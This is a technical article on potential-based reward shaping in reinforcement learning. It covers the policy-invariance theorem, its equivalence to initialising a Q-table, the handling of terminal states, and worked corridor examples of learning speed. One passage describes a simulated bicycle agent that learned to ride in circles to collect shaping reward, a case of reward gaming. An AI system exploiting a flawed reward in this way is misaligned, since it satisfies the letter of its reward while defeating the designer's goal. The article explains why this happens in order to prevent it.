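# How much learning speed is lost by restricting learned rewards to potential-based forms

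## Learned rewards, learning speed and the potential-based form

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Over many trials, the agent comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. The designer also uses the reward to specify the task, but a reward can specify the task perfectly and still give the agent almost nothing to learn from. For example, a chess program that receives 1 for a win and 0 at every other moment has a correctly specified goal but gets no feedback on its moves until the game ends.

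Designers have long dealt with this by adding a second reward during training, called a shaping reward, which rewards progress. More recent methods let a program learn the second reward from experience. With either method, the agent maximises the sum of the two rewards, and the behaviour that does so may not be the behaviour the designer wanted. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping reward that removes this risk. A function called the potential assigns a number to every state, and the shaping reward at each step is the (discounted) change in that number. Restricting a learned reward to this form makes it safe, but also excludes rewards that might have trained the agent faster.

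### States, returns and Q-values

The usual model of a reinforcement-learning task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for each such transition. "Markov" means that only the current state and action bear on what happens next. A run through the process from a starting state s₀ has a return, which is the discounted sum of its rewards:

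G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less, and the sum of discounted rewards stays finite even if the run never ends. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

Q-learning is one of the standard ways to find an optimal policy. In its tabular version the agent keeps a table with one entry, the Q-value Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent adjusts one entry:

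Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old one, and the step size α sets how much of that difference the agent corrects. Most Q-learning agents choose actions by the ε-greedy rule, which picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest Q-value. This exploration is myopic because the agent only takes occasional random steps and never deliberately heads for a part of the environment it has not seen.

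A corridor of 21 squares shows why this goes badly when rewards are sparse. The agent starts at the left end, can step left or right, and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the right end, where the episode stops. All Q-values start at zero. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every reward is 0, so the Q-values stay at zero and it has no reason to prefer right to left. It moves at random and takes 20 × 21 = 420 steps on average to reach the goal, 20 squares away. The first success changes only the Q-value for stepping right from the last square before the goal. In later episodes, the updates spread back towards the start, roughly a square at a time. If a step to the left instead sends the agent all the way back to the start, it needs 20 correct steps in a row, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average when it moves at random.

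In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) explain shaping in terms of this delay. In their account, good shaping rewards shorten the "reward horizon", which is roughly how far ahead the agent must look to judge an action correctly. Deep learning has not removed this difficulty. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) still lists sparse, delayed and weakly informative rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

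### The bicycle that rode in circles

The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) trace the idea of shaping to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in the 1930s trained animals to perform complex behaviour by guiding them through simpler pieces of it. The best-known failure of shaping in machine learning involves a simulated bicycle.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent first to keep a bicycle upright and then to ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), a close relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next and spreads each update over recent steps. The agent had nine actions, and they considered balancing learned once it stayed up for 1,000 seconds. The goal was a kilometre away, so a reward only for reaching it would have been very sparse. In their first experiments they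 therefore rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it received the reward on the half of each lap that faced the goal and no penalty on the other half.

Circling was a good policy given the rewards the agent received. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, reduces the problem to four states in a row with a goal beyond the fourth. Each step between the four states gives a reward of −1, the step into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Going straight from the first state to the goal therefore returns −3 + 100 = 97. Now add a bonus of 3 for every step to the right between the four states. A step right then gives 2 and a step left still gives −1, so a trip forward and back returns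 1. The agent can repeat that trip forever, which returns more than reaching the goal for any finite goal reward.

The fix is to subtract the same bonus for a step back that the agent gets for a step forward. Klassen gives the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, gives the goal 9 as well, and adds the change in potential to the reward at each step. A step right still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a step left now earns −1 − 3 = −4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did before any bonus was added. Going straight to the goal returns 106, which exceeds the original 97 by 9, the difference in potential between the goal and the first state.

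### The theorem and its proof

Ng and colleagues turned this into a general result. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and add to the task reward the shaping reward

F(s, a, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Then every policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is optimal without it, and the reverse holds too.

The proof consists of adding up what the agent collects in shaping rewards along a run s₀, s₁, s₂, …, with the discount applied:

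[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. After T steps two terms survive:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first of them shrinks to zero as the run goes on. What remains is −Φ(s₀), and it depends only on where the run began. So if G is the return on the task reward and G′ the return with shaping, then

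G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

for every run, and therefore for the expected return of every policy. Two policies that start in the same state both move by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and whichever was ahead stays ahead by the same margin.

Potential-based shaping is like climbing a hill, where the potential energy a climber gains depends on the heights of the start and the end, not on the path. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) made this comparison exact by developing a version of vector calculus, with discounting, in which potential-based shaping is the gradient of Φ.

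The theorem puts no condition on the quality of Φ, so a potential that misjudges every state still preserves the optimal policies, though it may well slow the agent down. Near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, because the gaps between policies do not change. The same argument, started from any state s instead of s₀, shows that the Q-value of each action in s falls by Φ(s) under any fixed policy, so the differences between actions in a state do not change. *Reward Shaping* proves this by working backwards from the last step, and credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975, well before the 1999 paper established the idea in reinforcement learning.

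When an episode ends after T steps, the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) does not vanish, so if final states have different potentials, the shaping reward favours some endings over others. One solution is to treat the final state as a place where the agent stays for ever, collecting γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T) at every later step. The discounted sum of these rewards exactly cancels the leftover term. Most training code stops at the end of the episode and never adds these rewards, so the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero.

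Ng and colleagues also showed that potential-based rewards are the only additive ones that are always safe. For any other shaping reward, there is some task in which it makes a suboptimal policy look optimal. Take a task whose reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is then optimal, so a safe shaping reward has to leave every policy optimal, which means it must give the same discounted total along any two routes from the same state. Call that total T(s). It satisfies T(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γT(s′), and writing Φ for −T turns this into F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A shaping reward that is safe in this task therefore has to be potential-based. The argument also works when the task reward isn't zero. If a shaping reward gives more along one route than another, it reverses the preference in a task whose reward favours the second route by slightly less than that gap.

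The claim is weaker than it may sound, because it concerns a designer who knows nothing about the task. According to the 1999 abstract, other transformations may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (the Markov decision process). Jenner and colleagues showed that potential-based shaping remains the only safe additive form even if the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, for example because a wall is in the way. This holds provided that wherever a state can lead to two different successors, there are separate actions that could lead to them. But their result, like the original, assumes that the shaping reward must be safe for every task reward and for all dynamics consistent with what the designer knows, so a designer who faces one particular task has more freedom.

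### Three classes of reward

If the agent in the first corridor receives a penalty of 1 for each step left and no added reward for a step right, the best policy is still to walk right. That policy never incurs the penalty, so it keeps its full return. Every other policy already had a lower return, and the penalty can only reduce it further. Yet the penalty is not potential-based, because it shifts the returns of different policies by different amounts. It does not change the return of the policy that walks right, but it greatly lowers the return of one that wanders.

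The fine is safe because of this corridor's layout. If the corridor is mirrored, so that the agent starts at the right end and has to reach the left, the fine exceeds the value of the goal, and the best policy is to stay away from the goal. A potential-based reward with the same numbers for the same squares would not change the optimal policy in either corridor, though in the second it might be useless or slow the agent down.

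The rewards a designer might add therefore fall into three nested classes. The narrowest contains the potential-based rewards, which are safe in every task. The next class contains the policy-preserving rewards, such as the fine, which keep the optimal policies of the task at hand optimal but may not do so in other tasks. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises, task by task, all the reward transformations that leave the optimal policies unchanged. The widest class contains the unrestricted rewards, which can take any form and include the one that sent the bicycle round in circles.

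The distinction matters for what "the cost of the restriction" means. Fix a learner, a set of tasks and a training budget. For a shaping reward F, let S(F) be the learning speed, measured as the area under the curve of task return against training steps. Only the task reward counts towards S(F); what the agent collects in shaping rewards does not. Write S₁ for the best value of S(F) among potential-based rewards, S₂ for the best among policy-preserving ones and S₃ for the best among all rewards. Because the classes are nested, S₁ ≤ S₂ ≤ S₃. The cost of the restriction is

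S₃ − S₁ = (S₃ − S₂) + (S₂ − S₁).

The first bracket is the learning speed lost by requiring the reward to preserve the optimal policy. The second is the further loss from requiring the potential-based form instead of allowing any policy-preserving reward. If most of the loss is in the second bracket, a designer can recover it by allowing a wider class of rewards and still keep the optimal policy. If most of it is in the first, the designer has to give up either some learning speed or some assurance that the optimal policy is preserved.

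### Learning a reward, and why the cost has no single value

Nobody can compute S₁, S₂ or S₃ directly except in very small problems, so researchers search for good rewards with a two-level method called bilevel optimisation. An inner loop trains an agent, either from scratch or from where it left off, on the task reward plus a shaping reward F_θ with adjustable parameters θ. An outer loop scores the resulting agent on the task reward alone, changes θ to raise that score, and passes the new reward back to the inner loop. The outer loop looks for the θ that maximises the expected task return of π(θ), the policy that the learner reaches within its budget when it trains on R + F_θ.

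The designer can restrict the search to potentials by letting θ define Φ and computing F from it, or leave it unrestricted by letting θ define F directly. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses a set-up of this general kind, in which a teacher supplies rewards to a learner that runs a specified algorithm, and performance means expected return on the original reward. Devidze treats invariance (the designed reward keeps the optimal policies) and informativeness (it speeds up learning) as independent properties. The potential-based form guarantees invariance, but informativeness depends entirely on the choice of Φ.

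The outer loop complicates the definition of lost learning speed. S₃ cannot be smaller than S₁, since the class of unrestricted rewards includes all the potential-based ones. A search can still do worse in the larger class, because it has more rewards to search through and may stop at a poor one. So when learned potentials beat unrestricted learned rewards in an experiment, the result reflects the search as well as the rewards. Another complication arises when the outer loop keeps changing the reward while the agent trains. The proof above assumed a fixed Φ, and Bahrpeyma describes how guarantees that hold for fixed potentials depend on further conditions once the shaping adapts.

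Even with a perfect search, the loss in learning speed would depend heavily on what the designer knows. Let V∗(s) be the highest expected return obtainable from state s. Klassen points out that with Φ = V∗ the optimal value of every state in the shaped task is zero, which "would make learning easy". In the corridor, each step right then earns a reward of exactly 0 and each step left earns a negative reward, so an agent that starts from a table of zeros stops choosing left in a square after trying it there once. Leaving aside its random ε-moves, it reaches the goal in its first episode in fewer than 60 steps, against an average of 420 without shaping. A designer who has V∗ can therefore make learning fast within the narrowest class, but has little need to, because the task is already nearly solved.

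More often the designer has a rough guess. Ng and colleagues tested a grid world in which each move gives a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random one. They tried a potential equal to minus the number of squares to the goal (counted along rows and columns) divided by 0.8, and another equal to half of that. In a second grid the agent had to collect flags in a fixed order, and the potential was based on the number of flags left. They report that such potentials substantially reduced learning time. They compared shaping only with no shaping, so the results show that the potential form can help, but not whether some other reward would have helped more.

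The designer's knowledge can also come from other tasks. In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) had an agent learn to predict intermediate rewards on a series of easier tasks and use the predictions on harder, related ones. For a single known task, there may be many policy-preserving rewards outside the potential form. As the range of tasks widens, a reward has to be safe in more of them at once, so fewer such rewards remain. In the limit, where the reward has to be safe under all dynamics and all task rewards, only potential-based rewards remain, by the theorem. S₂ − S₁ is then zero, and any remaining loss of learning speed comes from the safety requirement itself.

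The training budget matters because the outer loop scores the learner on what it achieves within that budget. Given enough steps, a tabular Q-learning agent that keeps trying every action, with suitably shrinking step sizes, learns an optimal policy under any policy-preserving reward, so the choice among such rewards affects only how soon it does so. On a short budget, a reward that would eventually mislead the agent can score higher than a policy-preserving one, because training stops before the reward lowers the agent's performance.

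The loss in learning speed also depends on the learner. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, some twenty years after Randløv and Alstrøm, researchers used more advanced algorithms to train a single agent to stay upright and steer a bicycle to the target without shaping. A learner that doesn't need shaping loses little when its shaping rewards are restricted to potential-based forms. An ε-greedy learner whose Q-table starts at zero relies much more on shaping, and for that learner, adding a potential-based reward is exactly equivalent to starting with different Q-values.

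## Why potential-based shaping equals a different starting Q-table

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves the equivalence by comparing two Q-learning agents, L and L′. L starts from some table Q₀(s, a), usually all zeros, and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of the task reward. L′ receives only the task reward, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s), with the state's potential added to each entry. Both use the same step size α and discount factor γ.

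Wiewiora showed that if L and L′ go through the same experiences, every update changes both Q-tables by the same amount. He also showed that if both then choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, they are equally likely to choose any given action. Together, these results mean that an observer could not distinguish L from L′ by their actions.

### Both tables change by the same amount

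An experience is a state s, an action a, the task reward r that followed, and the next state s′. After each experience a learner computes an error, which is the bracketed term in the Q-learning update, and adds α times that error to one entry. The errors of the two learners are

δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) for L,

δ′ = r + γ max Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a) for L′.

Let Δ(s, a) be the total change in L's entry for s and a since the start of training, and Δ′(s, a) the total change in the same entry of L′. Then

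Q(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) + Δ(s, a),

Q′(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) + Δ′(s, a).

The proof is by induction on the number of experiences. Before the first one, Δ and Δ′ are both zero everywhere, so they are equal. Now suppose they are equal after some number of experiences. Then Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s) for every state and action, and substituting this into the error of L′ gives

δ′ = r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

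The maximum is over actions, and Φ(s′) is the same for all of them, so it can move outside:

δ′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) = δ.

Both learners have the same error and step size, so they change the same entry by the same amount. Δ and Δ′ therefore remain equal after the next experience and, by induction, after any number of experiences.

The argument holds even if Φ is a poor guess, and it holds however the experiences were collected, including from a recording of another agent, in any order. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adapts the proof to tasks in which the reward, the values and the potential also depend on a goal, and to updates that average over all possible next states instead of using the one that occurred. That version also relies on moving the potential of s′ outside the maximum.

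For example, let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, let states A and B have potentials 0.5 and 1, and let Q₀ be zero everywhere. In one update, the agent moves from A to B and receives no task reward.

| | L (with shaping) | L′ (without shaping) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the action in A before the move | 0 | 0.5 |
| Highest value in B | 0 | 1 |
| Reward received | 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0 |
| Error | 0.4 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.4 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
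| Value of the action in A after the move | 0.2 | 0.7 |

L gets the 0.4 as a reward for moving to a better state. L′ gets the same 0.4 because its table already gives B a high value. The values after the move still differ by 0.5, the potential of A. If the agent makes the same move again, both errors are 0.2 and the values become 0.3 for L and 0.8 for L′. If it keeps repeating the move while the values in B stay fixed, the two values approach 0.4 and 0.9.

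### Both learners choose the same actions

Wiewiora calls a policy advantage-based if its action probabilities depend only on the differences between the Q-values in the current state. Adding the same number to all of these values doesn't change those probabilities. The Q-table of L′ is the Q-table of L with Φ(s) added to the value of every action in s, so an advantage-based policy gives both learners the same action probabilities.

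The greedy rule, which always takes the action with the highest value, is advantage-based, and so is ε-greedy. Boltzmann or softmax selection is too. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Adding Φ(s) to the value of every action in s multiplies all of these terms by exp(Φ(s)/τ), which cancels when they are scaled to sum to one. Suppose A has one other action, still untried. After the move in the table above, the values of the tried and untried actions are 0.2 and 0 for L, and 0.7 and 0.5 for L′. At a temperature of 0.1, both choose the tried action about 88% of the time.

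Together, these two results mean that L and L′ choose actions with the same probabilities throughout training. Their first action has the same probabilities, so each possible first experience is as likely for L as for L′. A given experience changes both tables by the same amounts, so their second action also has the same probabilities, and so on. If both use the same random numbers, they take exactly the same steps.

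L and L′ therefore have the same learning curve on the task reward. So for a tabular learner of this kind, S₁, the best learning speed available from potential-based rewards, is the speed of the best starting table of the form Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). This holds whether a designer wrote the potential by hand or an outer loop learned it before training began, because a fixed potential has the same effect as the corresponding starting table.

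The equivalence also explains why shaping does not change the optimal policy in the tabular case, without adding up rewards along a run. Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values from any starting values if it keeps exploring and its step sizes shrink suitably (Grześ, 2017, *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*). So L′ converges to the optimal values, and L converges to the same values minus Φ(s), which keeps the actions in each state in the same order.

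### Conditions of the equivalence

The proof assumes a table in which each state has its own entries, so adding Φ(s) to one state's entries doesn't affect other states, and each update changes only one entry. Neither holds for a neural network, because the same weights produce the values of all states.

The potential also has to stay fixed, because L′ receives it only once, before training starts. If a state's potential changes later, the change affects L's shaping rewards but not L′. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) proved that no starting table can then guarantee the same behaviour, although shaping with a changing potential can still preserve the optimal policies.

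Both learners must use the same step size. In the example, if L used 0.5 and L′ used 0.25, the new values would be 0.2 and 0.6, and the gap would shrink from 0.5 to 0.4. The tried action's value would then be 0.2 above an untried action's for L but only 0.1 above for L′, so a softmax rule would give the two learners different action probabilities. The step size may fall over time or differ between states, as long as both learners use the same one at each update.

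The shaping reward must also use the same discount factor as the learner's updates. If the shaping reward omitted the discount factor, L would receive a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for moving from A to B, while the error of L′ would still be 0.4.

The two learners behave differently under an action rule that depends on the absolute size of the Q-values, even though their tables change by the same amounts. One such rule chooses each action with a probability proportional to its value. After the move from A to B, L has values of 0.2 and 0, so it always repeats the action it tried. L′ has values of 0.7 and 0.5, so it repeats that action only 58% of the time.

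### Why final states need a potential of zero

The agent takes no action after an episode ends, so the value of the final state is zero by definition. This also holds for L′, which has no entry for that state to add a potential to. But if the designer gives the final state a nonzero potential, L still receives γ times that potential on its last step. The errors of L and L′ then differ by γΦ(s′), and the equivalence fails. This leftover term can also break the guarantee that shaping preserves optimal policies.

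Grześ gives an example in which one action from a state with a potential of 0 leads to a final state with a reward of 0, and a second action leads to a final state with a reward of 100. The agent should choose the second action. If the first final state has a potential of 1000 and the second has a potential of 10, then with γ = 0.9 the shaped rewards are 900 and 100 + 9 = 109, so the agent learns to choose the first action. It makes the same mistake for every γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. The corresponding L′ ends with values of 0 and 100 whatever its starting table, so it chooses correctly.

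Grześ had earlier suggested making the shaping reward zero on the last step, but this only moves the problem back by one step. Suppose the agent passes through one of two intermediate states, with potentials of 1000 and 10, before reaching endings worth 0 and 100 respectively. Without a shaping reward on the last step, the first route returns 0.9 × 1000 = 900, and the second returns 0.9 × 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 99. If the final states have a potential of zero instead, the shaping reward on the last step subtracts the intermediate state's potential. The returns become 900 + 0.9 × (0 − 1000) = 0 and 9 + 0.9 × (100 − 10) = 90, the same as without shaping.

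The rule also covers a constant added to every reward. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c to each reward is the same as shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 0.1 per step corresponds to a potential of 1 everywhere, and so to a starting Q-table with every entry higher by 1. In a task with an ending, the potential must be zero at the end, so the last step needs a penalty of 1 instead of 0.1. If the designer uses 0.1 there as well, the agent can avoid later penalties by finishing early, and the best policy may become to end the episode quickly with a bad outcome.

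Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the agent is in. Grześ treats the state where an episode stops as final, so its potential must be zero in that episode, though it can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. This matters when the learner assigns a value of zero to the state at the cut-off. If the learner instead uses its table to estimate what would have followed, the induction holds with the usual potential, because both learners read their entries for that state.

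### Sarsa, eligibility traces and other learners

Wiewiora proved the result only for Q-learning, but stated that it extends to Sarsa and other temporal-difference methods (methods that learn from the difference between successive estimates). The algebra for Sarsa is nearly the same, except that the update uses the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the maximum. In L′ this value is higher by Φ(s′) whichever action the agent takes. The errors match only if both learners take the same next action, which an advantage-based policy ensures if they use the same random numbers.

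He also stated that the result holds for versions of these algorithms with eligibility traces, such as the Sarsa(λ) that Randløv and Alstrøm used for their bicycle. An eligibility trace records how recently the agent visited each state-action pair. After each step, the learner applies the current error to all recent pairs in proportion to their traces. L and L′ have the same traces, because they have visited the same pairs, and the same errors, so each entry again changes by the same amount in both.

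Devlin and Kudenko report that the equivalence also holds when several agents learn at the same time. In that setting, however, starting values can influence which joint behaviour the agents settle on, so shaping can too. Shaping still does not change the set of Nash equilibria (the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own).

A starting table speeds up learning only if the learner uses its old values to compute new ones. The algorithm R-max instead builds a model of the task and plans with it, treating every state-action pair it has not tried often enough as if it led to the highest possible value. Grześ showed that the potentials of well-explored states cancel out of these plans. If the unexplored states have a potential of zero, even a very informative potential elsewhere has no effect on how R-max explores. A designer can guide R-max only through the potentials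 of the unexplored states, which must not be negative if R-max is to stay optimistic about them.

### A state potential does not rank actions

A potential gives each state one number, and L′ adds it to the starting Q-value of every action in that state. In the 21-square corridor, the agent can act in 20 squares and has two actions in each, so its table has 40 entries, but a potential sets only 20 numbers. Although a potential can make one square look better than the next, it can't make stepping right look better than stepping left in the same square. If Q₀ is zero, the agent's first choice in every square is therefore a tie.

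The potential guides the agent only after it has tried an action. Even with Φ = V∗, the agent in the corridor stops choosing left in a square only after it has tried left there once. For L′ with γ = 0.9, the action values in the last three squares before the goal start at 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A step left from the middle square has a target of 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73, so its value falls below that of a step right.

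Müller and Kudenko turned this into a condition on the first update. If every entry of L starts at the same value q, the first try of an action raises its value only if the task and shaping rewards add up to more than (1 − γ)q. Otherwise the value stays the same or falls, and the agent tends to try something else. With q = 0, γ = 0.9 and no task reward, a step from a potential of 0.5 to one of 1 earns a shaping reward of 0.4, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. But a step from 5 to 5.2 earns 0.9 × 5.2 − 5 = −0.32, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat it, even though it led to a better state. From a potential of 5, the potential has to rise by more than about 0.56 for the step's value to increase.

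Müller and Kudenko also tested how much the starting Q-value matters with a perfect potential, Φ = V∗. An agent had to cross a 25 by 25 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, with a reward only at the goal. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, learning did not converge within 100,000 steps. A start at 1 forces the agent to try every action, perhaps several times, before the best one stands out. With a start at −1, the agent may settle on whichever poor action it tries first. A start at zero converged fast, but the agent took many more steps to perform steadily, because untried actions looked as good as the optimal ones it had found. They removed this problem with a slightly pessimistic start, 0.01 away from zero, so that an optimal action gains value as soon as the agent tries it.

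By Wiewiora's result, these agents are the same as unshaped ones whose Q-tables start at V∗ + 1, V∗ − 1 and so on. The sum of Q₀ and Φ determines how they learn, so an excellent potential can fail because of a poor choice of Q₀. An experiment with a single Q₀ therefore gives limited evidence about a potential.

### Advice about actions

A designer may know which actions are good, not only which states are. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) extended shaping to potentials Φ(s, a) that depend on both the state and the action. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) describes the two forms of this method, look-ahead and look-back advice, and extends it to policies that choose actions at random.

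Look-ahead advice adds the reward

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The terms cancel along a run as before, but what remains now depends on the first action, so the shaped value of a in s is the true value minus Φ(s, a). This offset can reverse the order of the actions. Suppose that right is truly worth 1 and left 0.8, and that the designer gives right a potential of 0.5 and left a potential of 0. The shaped values are then 0.5 for right and 0.8 for left, and a greedy agent ends up choosing left although the advice was correct.

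The solution is to change the action rule as well, so that the agent adds the potential back and takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). In the example these sums are 1 and 0.8, so the agent chooses right. At the start of training, when the learned values are all zero, the sums are 0.5 and 0, so the agent follows the advice from its first step.

Look-back advice compares the current state-action pair with the previous one. The term left after cancelling depends on the previous action instead of the current one, so the ranking of the actions is unchanged. However, the reward now depends on the previous state and action, which the current state does not record.

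The same algebra applies to look-ahead advice. An agent with this advice and the changed action rule behaves like an unshaped agent that uses the ordinary rule and starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s, a). Since Φ(s, a) can be anything, the advice can reproduce any starting table, including those that rank the actions. In the corridor, an agent whose table starts at the optimal Q-values reaches the goal in 20 steps, leaving aside its random ε-moves, while an agent with Φ = V∗ and a table of zeros may take nearly 60. Getting this advantage requires more knowledge, because the designer must know something about individual actions.

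### Wiewiora's recommendation

Wiewiora concluded that for a task with discrete states, a designer should write the potential into the starting Q-table and leave out the shaping rewards. This leaves fewer ways to make a mistake, because the designer doesn't have to match a shaping reward's discount factor to the learner's, and final states need no special treatment since they have no table entries. The program can also fill in a state's entries when the agent first reaches it, so the designer doesn't have to compute every state's potential beforehand.

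He made an exception for continuous states, where the learner has to represent its values with a restricted family of functions. The potential can be any function of the state, including one the learner could not represent as a starting estimate, so shaping may still help there. He left that case to future research.

He also warned that the starting values of a Q-table strongly affect how long an agent takes to find a goal. Because shaping is equivalent to setting those values, a designer has to choose a potential as carefully as a starting table.

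## How much a better starting estimate can speed up learning

A different starting table can give a tabular Q-learner everything that a potential can. Starting values can decide whether an agent finds its goal in a feasible time. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, studied agents that have to find a goal without knowing what their actions do. Earlier researchers had concluded that ordinary reinforcement learning needs exponential time for this, even when actions have no random effects. Koenig and Simmons proved that the time becomes polynomial (it grows like a fixed power of the number of states) if the designer either penalises the agent for every action or changes the starting values.

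These two remedies are nearly the same, because a constant penalty per step has the same effect as raising every starting value, except on the last step. When reaching the goal is the only way an episode can end, that difference merely makes the goal more attractive.

The two researchers' earlier workshop paper, *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993), gives the size of the polynomial. Their agent starts with a table of zeros, loses 1 for every action and always takes the action with the highest value. In a task with n states, where actions have fixed effects and every state is reachable from every other, the number of steps it needs to reach the goal grows at worst like n³. The penalty works because every fruitless step lowers an entry in the table, so places the agent has already searched come to have lower values than places it has not.

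No search that starts without knowledge has a worst-case order better than n³ steps, where n is the number of states. Koenig and Simmons constructed a chain in which every state has one action leading forward and one leading back to each earlier state. An unlucky agent tries all the backward actions first and needs (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 166,650 for 100 states.

However, a starting table does not replace memory. In another of their examples, with 101 states, Q-learning can need at least 62,475 steps. A version that also records a map and takes the shortest known route to each untried action needs at most 3,974.

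### A corridor of ten squares

A small example shows how much a potential can speed up learning when the designer does know something about the task. A corridor has ten squares and a goal beyond the tenth. In every square, "right" moves the agent one square on and "left" sends it back to square 1. The step into the goal gives a reward of 1, and all other steps give 0. The agent is a greedy Q-learner with γ = 0.9 that breaks ties at random. The calculations below leave out random ε-moves.

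If the table starts at zero and there is no shaping, every choice before the first success is a coin toss, and the agent needs ten correct choices in a row. Let E(k) be the average number of steps it takes to get k in a row. The agent first has to get k − 1 in a row, then takes one more step, and half the time that step sends it back to the beginning:

E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + ½ E(k), so E(k) = 2 E(k − 1) + 2.

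This gives 2, 6, 14 and so on, up to E(10) = 2¹¹ − 2 = 2,046. The first success changes only the value of going right in square 10, so the second takes 1,023 steps on average, and the third 512. The first ten successes take about 4,117 steps in total, although the shortest route is ten steps.

Now suppose the designer uses the optimal values V∗ as the potential: 1 in square 10, 0.9 in square 9, and so on down to 0.39 in square 1. As in the 21-square corridor, a step right earns a total of 0 and a step left earns less, so the agent tries left at most once in each square. A wrong choice in square k adds k steps, one for the move and k − 1 to walk back, so even the unluckiest agent reaches the goal within 10 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 65 steps.

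The average is about 51.9, which is higher than it needs to be. Going right earns 0, so its value stays equal to the initial value of 0 for going left, which the agent hasn't tried. The agent may therefore still choose left each time it returns to the square.

The designer can break these ties by lowering the potential by 0.01 in every square, while keeping it at zero at the goal. A step right to another square then earns 0.001, and one success is enough to make right the preferred action. In each square the agent now goes left first with probability one half, and if it goes right first it never goes left at all. The average falls to

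10 + ½ (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 37.5 steps.

After that, every episode takes ten steps, so ten successes take 127.5 steps instead of 4,117.

An unrestricted reward cannot beat this. Suppose a designer gives +1 for each step right and −1 for each step left to a learner with a discount factor of 0, which learns only the immediate reward of each action. That learner also prefers right after trying either action once, so it also needs 37.5 steps on average. No other reward can do better when the table starts at zeros, because a reward reaches the agent only after it has acted. The first choice in each square is equally likely to be left or right whatever the reward, and a wrong first choice in square k always adds at least k steps.

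Restricting rewards to potential-based forms therefore loses no learning speed in the corridor. Allowing all rewards (S₃) does no better than S₁, because with a potential the agent already achieves the best possible first episode and takes the shortest route from then on.

| What the designer supplies | Average steps to first success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (table of zeros) | 2,046 |
| Potential V∗ | 51.9 |
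| Potential V∗ lowered by 0.01 | 37.5 |
| +1 for right, −1 for left, learner with a discount factor of 0 | 37.5 |
| Starting table equal to the optimal Q-values | 10 |

The agent reaches the goal faster only if the starting table already ranks the two actions in each square, as the optimal Q-values do.

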